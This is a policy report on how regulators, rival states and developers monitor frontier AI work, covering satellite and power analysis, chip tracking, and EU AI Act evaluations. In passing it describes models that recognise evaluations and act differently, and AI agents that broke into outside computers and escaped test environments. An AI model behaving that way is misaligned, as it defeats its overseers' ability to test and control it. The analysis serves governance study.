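# Risks of Coercive Outside Monitoring of Frontier AI Development, and the Role of Verification

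## Who watches frontier AI development, and what makes the watching coercive

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and many others want to know what those companies are doing or to stop some of it. An outside party is anyone other than the developer who monitors the work or interferes with it. Monitoring is coercive when the developer has not freely agreed to it, because the law requires it, someone uses threats to obtain it, or someone does it in secret. Coercive monitoring can reveal dangerous work that a developer would rather hide. It can also damage a system during training, or lead a rival state to conclude that an attack is coming. The main alternative is verification, which means using methods that a party has accepted to check whether it is following an agreed rule.

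### How developers build a frontier model

To train a frontier model, a developer buys or rents many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. The chips process a vast body of text and other data while software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Researchers call this processing compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, the compute used to train frontier systems has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The board concludes that compute is among the most promising things for an outsider to check. Chips are physical and countable, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

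Long training runs are sometimes interrupted, so developers save checkpoints, copies of the weights from which a run can restart. A checkpoint is also a working, if unfinished, model that a researcher can test. The finished weights are a set of files, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. Anthropic's policy paper *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes weights and training infrastructure as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. According to *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, Anthropic has since moved the initial training of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January, partly to protect the weights better.

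After this initial training, or pretraining, the developer refines the model for particular tasks and behaviours in a stage called post-training. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a press account of an international scientific assessment, attributes a growing share of recent improvement to post-training. An outsider who looks only for one enormous pretraining run may therefore miss part of what makes a model capable.

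Developers test their models at several points. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, finds that companies' policies schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Some policies also commit the company to halt development if a worrying capability appears before adequate safeguards are in place. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This makes test results weaker evidence for the developer and for any outsider who relies on them.

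A company can also use a model internally before releasing it, including in research on the next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this use of AI to build AI had been the main cause of drastically faster progress since about the summer. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after training a model before using it to improve its successors, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. An outside party that waits for public release may therefore start looking too late. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the AI Futures newsletter, adds that a wide gap between internal and public models makes it more likely that capabilities will advance faster than society can understand and react to them.

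### Four kinds of outside party

A regulator has legal authority over the developer. It wants to know what dangerous things a model can do, whether the safeguards work and what has already gone wrong. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators, disclose results and incidents, and answer to the government. There is more disagreement about what a regulator should be able to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and would let the government block unsafe models, according to the Common Dreams article *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar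 and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. To enforce that ban, a regulator would have to look for work that no company could disclose without admitting it had broken the law.

Rival states have no such authority over a foreign company. They want to know how capable the company's systems are, how quickly they are improving and whether they have military uses. They can learn some of this through national technical means, which are a state's own tools for monitoring another state remotely, such as satellites and signal interception. A rival state may also want the weights or want the project to fail.

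A rival developer wants a commercial advantage. It would gain from a competitor's weights and methods, and it can sometimes get part of the same benefit through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the competitor's model. In its policy paper, Anthropic asks for a channel through which developers can report distillation attempts to a government agency. Rival developers also have a more respectable reason to watch each other. A company that slows down for safety falls behind unless its competitors do the same, so it needs evidence that they have. Amodei describes placing outside evaluators inside each company as the key step in making commitments to slow down checkable.

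A treaty body for frontier AI, an international organisation that would check whether states keep to an agreement, is still a proposal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sketches one possible arrangement, in which a developer would notify its government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the compute would confirm the notification before granting access to the chips. Such a treaty body would need to know only what the rule covers, such as how much compute a declared run used, and would not need the model itself. But cheats would be hard to catch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on an AI project and potentially billions more on defeating the checks.

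### Two fears behind intervention

One reason to interfere with somebody else's AI project is the fear that the developer will lose control of its system. Training rewards a model's behavior regardless of the motives behind it, so a system that behaves well in training may pursue other goals elsewhere. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard loss of control as the default outcome if companies soon build AI that far surpasses people. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an eventual international halt, and many researchers put the risk lower. But the worry extends beyond campaigners. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher. Foreigners claim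 an interest in preventing such a failure because it would spread beyond the country where it began.

The other fear is that one state or company gains decisive power. If AI systems could rapidly improve their successors, a small lead might quickly grow into a large one. Some analysts worry that the leader could then find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile defence good enough to make the rival's nuclear deterrent useless. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such attempts even if superintelligent AI were behind them. Others expect espionage to erode any lead. The fear can do harm even if it is mistaken. Rendall and colleagues, who report these doubts, point out that states afraid of a rival's decisive advantage have in the past resorted to preventive war, attacking the rival to stop it from becoming stronger later.

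Someone who fears that a rival will lose control of its system has a reason to share safety research with that rival, while someone who fears that the rival will succeed and dominate everyone else has a reason to withhold help and slow the project down. Governments can hold both fears at once, and fear of losing the race may push a developer to skimp on safety, making an accident more likely. It is therefore hard to predict from a state's motive for watching what it will do with what it finds.

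### From consent to secret intrusion

Outside monitoring is least coercive when the developer consents to it, and a developer that consents also sets the terms. In November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot on OpenAI's premises, in which Transluce will review the company's own tests of model behaviour. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive,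 Sam Altman, had promised.

Accounts differ on how freely OpenAI consented. ITPro writes that political pressure forced OpenAI to agree, and cites the company's reference to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and leading technology companies. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary critical of the scheme's limits, says that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. Both descriptions are fair. OpenAI could have refused without breaking a law, though refusing might have done it considerable political harm. Such pressure falls short of coercion, but it shows that the boundary between consent and coercion is not sharp.

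Legal compulsion removes the option of refusing. California sued OpenAI at around the same time, and its attorney general alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". A court can order a defendant to produce internal records, even ones it would not have shown to an evaluator. The developer still has some protection because it can contest the order before a judge.

A state under threat has no such recourse. A rival might tell it to admit inspectors to a data centre or see it disabled. Barnett and Scher describe a related scenario, "Threat of Sabotage", in which countries slow each other's AI projects by threatening to interfere with them. It resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that states will hold back from dangerous AI projects because rivals would sabotage those projects.

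Secret intrusion is at the far end, where the developer does not know that anybody is looking. The most prominent recent example is an allegation involving a chip supplier. In October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the upheaval that followed. Huang told lawmakers that he did not think he had given the former executive sensitive information, according to *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Such uncertainty is typical of secret intrusion, because the target often cannot establish afterwards what the other side learned.

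### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means finding out what somebody is doing, whether or not a rule forbids it. Verification means checking conduct against a rule that the parties have agreed to. Enforcement means making somebody stop. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists three uses for verification: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting a party prove that it complies. Spying has no equivalent of the third use, because a state cannot easily reassure a rival with information the rival stole.

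The dispute over Megaspeed illustrates all three activities. The monitoring was done by US Commerce Department agents, who spent months investigating whether the company had smuggled chips. Nvidia has since announced that some overseas cloud providers must verify the location of its chips, which is close to verification, though the requirement comes from a supplier and no treaty backs it. On November 23 the Commerce Department moved to enforcement by putting Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to the company. Future hardware may make these activities harder to separate, since the UN board expects that some verification technologies could also prevent violations.

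Errors in monitoring lead to errors in enforcement. Suppose, for illustration, an authority watches 100 data centres, two of which break a rule, and its methods catch 90% of violators but also flag 5% of compliant sites. It will flag about seven data centres, and about five of those will be innocent. If the authority responds by requesting records, the false alarms create some paperwork. If it responds with sabotage, most of the data centres it damages will have followed the rule. This problem is likely to be worse for AI than for older weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong.

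Enforcement in turn affects how much outsiders can learn. A developer that expects a fine after an accident has some reason to report late, and one that expects a foreign state to disable its data centre has reason to conceal it or move the work. The UN board notes that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks that depend on where the chips are. The outside party then sees less and grows more suspicious. Barnett and Scher find the same weakness in their "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, which stays stable only while rivals can see each other's projects well and could still disrupt them.

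Agreed verification could interrupt this cycle by giving developers and states a reason to let others observe their work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can trust others to do the same, since unilateral restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey posted on the forum LessWrong by a self-described non-expert, judges that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres run again under supervision, so states would give up less by signing.

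These questions became practical in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside evaluators. The White House Accord, the strikes on data centres, the Nvidia affair and the new US-China incident channel brought in governments and armed force. Congress may also become involved. After the November elections, incoming Democratic committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies and chip exports. Lau and colleagues note that one bill under revision would require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

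## What outsiders can observe without permission

Outsiders learn a good deal about frontier AI without asking permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that a state can use without a suspect's approval: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Most have been used in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, uses satellite images to check what states tell it about their nuclear activities. Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications and break into company networks, and anyone can question a public model.

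In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that a state acting alone can discover the broad features of another state's AI effort, such as its investment in chips and power. They do not think it can reliably find out what those chips are computing.

### Satellite and thermal images

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and a large data centre needs so much cooling equipment that some of it usually stands outside or on the roof. The research group Epoch AI uses this equipment to estimate computing capacity from above. According to its *Methodology*, analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and use manufacturers' specifications to work out how much heat the units can remove. From that they calculate how much power the computers can draw, and then how many chips of the type the owner probably uses could run on that power. For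 a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers that have two 5.5-metre fans each, this method gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that its estimates of computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

A series of images also shows construction progress, which companies do not always report accurately. On April 21, 2025, the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, includes an image from 18 days earlier that shows a building with unfinished foundations. In Memphis, Tennessee, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at a data centre of the AI developer xAI, which had permits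 for 15.

Once a building is finished, its exterior changes less, but moving fans are one remaining sign of activity. In Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*, analysts judged a Huawei building in Inner Mongolia to be operational in August 2026 partly because coloured streaks in the image showed cooling fans turning. Thermal images are more direct evidence, and they are no longer available only to governments. SatVu launched a thermal satellite with 3.5-metre resolution in March 2026, and the catalogue page UP42's *SatVu* offers its images for sale. SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining company's working data centre in Rockdale, Texas. Such an image can establish that computers are running, but heat alone does not distinguish AI chips from bitcoin machines.

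Small sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. A site of 10,000 draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site of 1,000 has chillers like those on a hospital or hotel, and a site of 100 fits into a 12-metre container. The evidence for a detection limit near 10 MW comes from a single study, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

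These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Wasil and colleagues mention underground construction and concealed cooling as ways to defeat remote sensing, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds underwater data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Many sites go unnoticed even when nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are American.

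### Electricity and chip records

A data centre draws a large load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. An analyst with a utility's records can look for that pattern. But cold stores, telephone exchanges, cryptocurrency mines and some factories have flat loads too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines, some as large as 500 MW. Getting the records also requires the utility's cooperation or, as Wasil and colleagues acknowledged, espionage. A data centre with its own power plant may hardly appear in them at all.

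Planning documents can reveal a project before it uses any electricity. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centres, linked a planned 7.65 GW gas plant in West Texas to Amazon, and says Amazon then confirmed its findings. The firm found the link in a few hours, using a database that took two and a half years to build. Searching planning documents works best where local governments put permits online, and many countries publish far less than the United States does.

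Chip production is so concentrated that analysts can estimate the total and trace much of it to buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten find that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data have a known corporate owner. They expect further work to reduce the remaining 4.5 million to perhaps a million, which would set a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips over searching for secret buildings.

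Outsiders can also use supply limits to estimate how many chips a rival could produce in the future. Huawei's chips need high-bandwidth memory, which China produces in small quantities. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production figures to estimate where AI chips end up.

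Customs data and financial records become less reliable when buyers use shell companies or older chips. They also do not include computing rented abroad, and according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud providers publish no figure for how much Chinese customers use. Researchers therefore have a fair idea of how many chips are in China but know much less about how much computing Chinese developers can use.

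### Intercepts, intrusions and insiders

Intercepted messages could reveal what a satellite cannot, such as when a company plans to start a run and what it hopes to achieve, but it is hard to say how often they do. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the smallest project that signals intelligence could find, and they note that a careful target can suppress the signals. One public episode suggests that intelligence agencies can miss important developments. Jason Ross Arnold recounts in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, though their agencies may already have known about the model.

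Breaking into a developer's network can yield the training code, the records of a run and the weights. No other remote method gives such direct evidence of what a company is training. In 2025 Arnold considered security at American developers "shockingly lax" and thought Chinese ones much harder to infiltrate. In a shared building, a tenant with physical access may also be able to tamper with a neighbour's equipment. Lawfare reports that the US Commerce Department drafted restrictions on the sale of Chinese equipment for American data centres, but that the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing. Stolen files show a project at only one moment, and they may be out of date or planted.

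Insiders can explain what a project is for. Wasil and colleagues took as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward scheme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three informants received a total of $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. An equivalent for AI would have to reach employees whose government might stop them from making contact, and a small secret project has few employees to reach. Leaks still happen, and in one leaked transcript DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's chips in unusual detail. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* checks several of his statements against technical papers and supply-chain data. Such checks are sensible because even a well-placed source can exaggerate or be wrong.

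### Questions to public models

Anyone with an account can test a released model on mathematics, programming or military planning and compare the results with those of other models. If the developer has published the weights, as many Chinese companies do, outsiders can also run the model on their own machines and examine it without the developer watching. Such testing gives strong evidence of the model's minimum abilities but weaker evidence of its limits, because safeguards may block an answer and a better prompt may bring out an ability that the tester missed. It also reveals little about the company's unreleased models.

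### A 145-day training run seen from outside

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the run achieves 40% of that. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the run takes about 145 days. Each chip and its share of the server draw 1.4 kW, so the computers draw 140 MW in total. Cooling and other equipment raise the site's total to between 168 and 196 MW if overhead is within the 20% to 40% range that Epoch AI normally assumes.

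| Quantity | True value | What an outsider could estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the computers | 140 MW | From cooling units, probably between 100 and 196 MW; more closely from electricity meters |
| Number of chips | 100,000 | About 71,000 to 140,000 from that power range, if the analyst knows the type of chip |
| Peak speed of a chip | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | Available from a data sheet, if the analyst knows the type of chip |
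| Share of peak speed achieved | 40% | Not visible from outside |
| Length of the run | 145 days | Meters show how long the load lasts, but not when one job ends and another begins |
| Total compute | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | At most 1.25 × 10²⁷ in 145 days, assuming 100,000 chips at full speed |

A satellite analyst would probably find the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia and get its size roughly right, but its computing capacity also depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 MW of computer power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 2.1 kW per equivalent, roughly twice the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use for Nvidia hardware. An analyst who mistook Huawei's chips for Nvidia's could therefore overestimate the site's capacity by a factor of about two.

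The figures in the table do not show what the chips are doing. The chips could spend 145 days training one large model, training fifty small ones or answering customers' questions. In principle, rapid changes in power use might help an observer distinguish these uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this difficult if a state is trying to deceive the observer, though temporary access to the code would make it easier. The observer also cannot always tell who is using the chips, because AI developers rent computing from larger companies. Epoch AI says it sometimes does not know who uses a site even when it has analysed the building perfectly.

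### What makes remote observation weaker

A developer could spread the same run over 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would then draw 7 MW for its computers and less than 10 MW in total, below the size at which the image-recognition software failed. The sites would have to exchange weight updates over long distances, which can slow training. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this slowdown will be small, in order to test verification under pessimistic conditions. Each site would also need its own builders, suppliers and power connections, any of which might reveal the project.

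Better algorithms have a similar effect. If a new method produced the same model with a tenth of the compute, 10,000 of the example's chips could train it in 145 days on 14 MW. If the method needed only a hundredth, 1,000 chips could train it in the same time on 1.4 MW, and the building would look like many ordinary ones. A compute threshold that covers dangerous projects today may therefore miss equally dangerous ones in a few years. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls.

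Reinforcement learning makes it harder to classify the sites that outsiders find. In this kind of post-training, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, the same operation a model performs when it answers a customer. Post-training can also require little computing. One of the proposed treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP and sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. A thousand of the example's chips would reach the post-training limit in about three days.

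Some of the most important progress leaves no physical trace until someone uses it. For example, a few researchers may work out how to train a model with less data or find a better design for it. Outsiders might notice that these researchers have stopped publishing or changed jobs, but people do both for many innocent reasons.

### Can anyone see when a project becomes dangerous?

MAIM depends on states knowing when a rival's project has become dangerous enough to sabotage. In his AI Frontiers essay, Arnold doubts that they will, arguing in effect that AI projects have no observable threshold. He considers chips, data centres and compute unreliable proxies for progress because better algorithms and new ways of learning from data can matter as much. A breakthrough may come too quickly for intelligence agencies to recognise it, and what he calls the "detectable window" may shrink until nobody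 can act in time. Work spread over many laboratories stretches the agencies' resources further. Spying itself also raises tensions, since someone who can measure a rival's progress can often steal it.

Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that China was racing towards superintelligence, and sabotage the project. Or it might not learn of a new model design until China had an overwhelming advantage. A government that feared missed threats more than false alarms would have a reason to attack on weak evidence.

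Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* claims that the huge chillers of a large data centre are hard to hide. This is largely right for big sites. The 140 MW cluster in the example is well above the size at which detection becomes doubtful. According to the Federation of American Scientists, most data centres take 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation, so a rival would usually have long notice of a cluster like that. But chillers reveal only a site's capacity. Once the site is running, its owner can switch it from serving customers to training a dangerous model without changing anything a satellite would notice.

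Whether outsiders can observe a threshold therefore depends on where states draw it. If states object to any cluster above a certain size, they can often see when somebody builds one, but they will also object to many harmless data centres. If they object to a certain level of capability, Arnold is right that no outward sign shows when a developer reaches it. DeepSeek's success, his main example, supports a narrower conclusion than he sometimes draws. It showed that a company can do more with less computing than outsiders expect, but not that computing has stopped mattering. Developers are still paying for enormous amounts of it, with 15.7 GW of computer power across the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers. Outsiders can still use large clusters to judge who could train a frontier model, though clusters are little help in judging who is close to a breakthrough.

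### What rival developers learn, and where the law stops them

Rival developers lack a state's spying powers but understand the work better than most governments do. They can use commercial satellite images to estimate when a competitor's next cluster will be ready. They learn more by hiring a competitor's researchers, who know which ideas worked and, just as usefully, which ones failed. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids those employees to bring confidential files or disclose protected methods, but they remember what they learned, so it is hard to police the line between a secret and general expertise.

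Anyone may use published work within the limits of patents and licences. A paper may describe a method in enough detail to copy, and published weights let a competitor inspect the finished model. But companies choose what to publish, and they may want to impress investors or their own government. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China treats the claim's technical plausibility as an open question to investigate, and a competitor deciding how much to spend on its own chips would have to do the same.

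A rival can train its own model on a competitor's outputs, a technique called distillation, to gain some of the original model's skill at a fraction of the cost. This does not give the rival the original weights or show how the competitor produced them. The rival can copy only what the public model's answers contain, so it always works from a product that the developer has already released.

American trade-secret law generally allows a company to study a product it obtained lawfully and work out how it was made. The main legal barrier to distillation is often the terms of service of leading American developers, which forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. Most countries criminalize breaking into a competitor's computers to take the weights, but usually not sending too many queries to a public model. A developer that detects distillation can close the accounts and sue.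 But if a foreign company bought access through intermediaries, the developer may struggle to prove who sent the queries, and a domestic court order may not take the copied model out of use.

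## Compelled access by regulators, and accidents during outside testing

Regulators can order a developer to hand over information that rivals, spies and satellite analysts have to guess at. The European Union's AI Act grants some of the widest powers of this kind. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce the act against the companies that build them on August 2, 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must address dangers such as loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) covers any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters, so American and Chinese developers that do so must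 also comply.

### What the EU can demand

The Commission normally begins by requesting information under Article 91, which entitles it to documents and anything else it needs to check whether a developer is following the rules. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

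If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks (dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole), particularly after the Act's scientific panel of independent experts issues an alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments of its own, the Commission can make them binding.

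Article 101 backs these powers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover would face a maximum of €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for withholding information or access as well as for breaking the Act's safety rules, so a company could be fined for refusing a test even if its model turned out to be harmless. But these articles do not authorise officials to enter a data centre and seize a model. A developer that refuses access keeps its weights but risks a fine and the loss of its European customers.

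### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms received questions. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside experts should evaluate a model, because the Act requires developers of very capable models to use such experts.

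These requests came after AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers that summer. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On November 6 the office asked the two companies more specific questions about the incidents. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

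Virkkunen explained the follow-up to Portuguese journalists, saying that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. This limits what Article 91 can achieve, because even a large fine cannot make a developer disclose an incident it has not noticed.

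The replies reached Brussels on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

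Any such proceedings will have to deal with the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The lawyers Constantin cites think the exemption covers the companies' tests. KultureGeek, however, points to Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that arise from development. Bloomberg's sources similarly say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

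The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that no customer can use yet, and weaker for tests on a model that the developer already sells. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though legislators probably had planned trials in mind, not escapes. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the Commission cannot examine a system while its developer is using it internally to build the next one.

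### One evaluation, from order to remedy

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets detailed rules for compelled evaluations, from access to the model to the length of the developer's written defence. The rules took effect on August 10, 2026, and let the developer object at almost every stage.

A case might begin with an alert from the scientific panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether it needs to act, according to Stieffatre, in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. The order must give reasons and a deadline. The developer could reply that its earlier answers were good enough or that the research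 exemption applies, and could take the dispute to the EU's courts. The dialogue is also risky for the regulator because it reveals the regulator's concerns, and a dishonest company could use the time to tidy its records or adjust the model.

The Commission may ask only for access that suits the evaluation's purpose, so a developer has an incentive to describe that purpose narrowly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that testing one component can give a false impression of the whole, because risk also comes from a company's hardware and how it makes decisions. The accidents of 2026 support this warning, since questioning a model would not have revealed that somebody had misconfigured its test network. A wider order would let inspectors catch more such faults, but it would also expose more of the company's secrets to them.

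Once the two sides have settled the scope, the developer has to give access to its systems. The English text on EUR-Lex lists source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to inspect and change the system's state during use. The Commission can ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" and more. It can also set minimum standards for speed and capacity, which stops a developer from nominally complying with a connection too slow for serious testing. Heavy testing on a system that serves customers could slow it down, and a mistaken change by an evaluator could affect the answers they receive. Testing a separate copy of the model avoids both problems, but somebody has to provide the chips to run it.

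The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, where this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. This power is useful because a developer that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them. But companies also use logs to detect intruders and agents that have left their test environment. If those logs are off, the evaluators need to keep their own and have someone monitor them while the test runs.

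When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider any ownership, staff or resources they share with AI companies, and any contract they have had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can submit reasoned objections to an expert. The four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November could therefore face questions about their independence, even in a test of another company's model. The Commission does not have to exclude them, and if it did, it would lose some of the people who know most about testing frontier models.

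The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). On the developer's premises, the weights can stay in place and experienced staff are nearby, but the company controls much of what evaluators see. In a Commission facility, the evaluators control the machines, but they must either bring the weights in or connect to the developer remotely. They may also be running an unfamiliar system without the engineers who understand it, and a government facility's network can be faulty too.

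If the evaluators find a problem, the Commission can open proceedings and send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the Commission can ignore anything that arrives late. Both sides may reasonably dispute the results. The model may have behaved differently because it recognised a test, or the evaluators may have used prompts that no real user would write. Brundage and colleagues add that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system. A developer could release a new version before its reply about the old one is due.

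To defend itself, the developer can ask for the Commission's file, which may contain secrets belonging to other companies, such as a customer that complained about the model. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted documents, and they must not work for the developer. Any of them who takes a job with the developer, or with another company in the same markets, within three years must tell the Commission. These precautions limit how many people read the secrets, but those who do will still remember them. The arrangement may also discourage informal help, because anyone who volunteers documents for the case agrees that the other side's advisers may see them.

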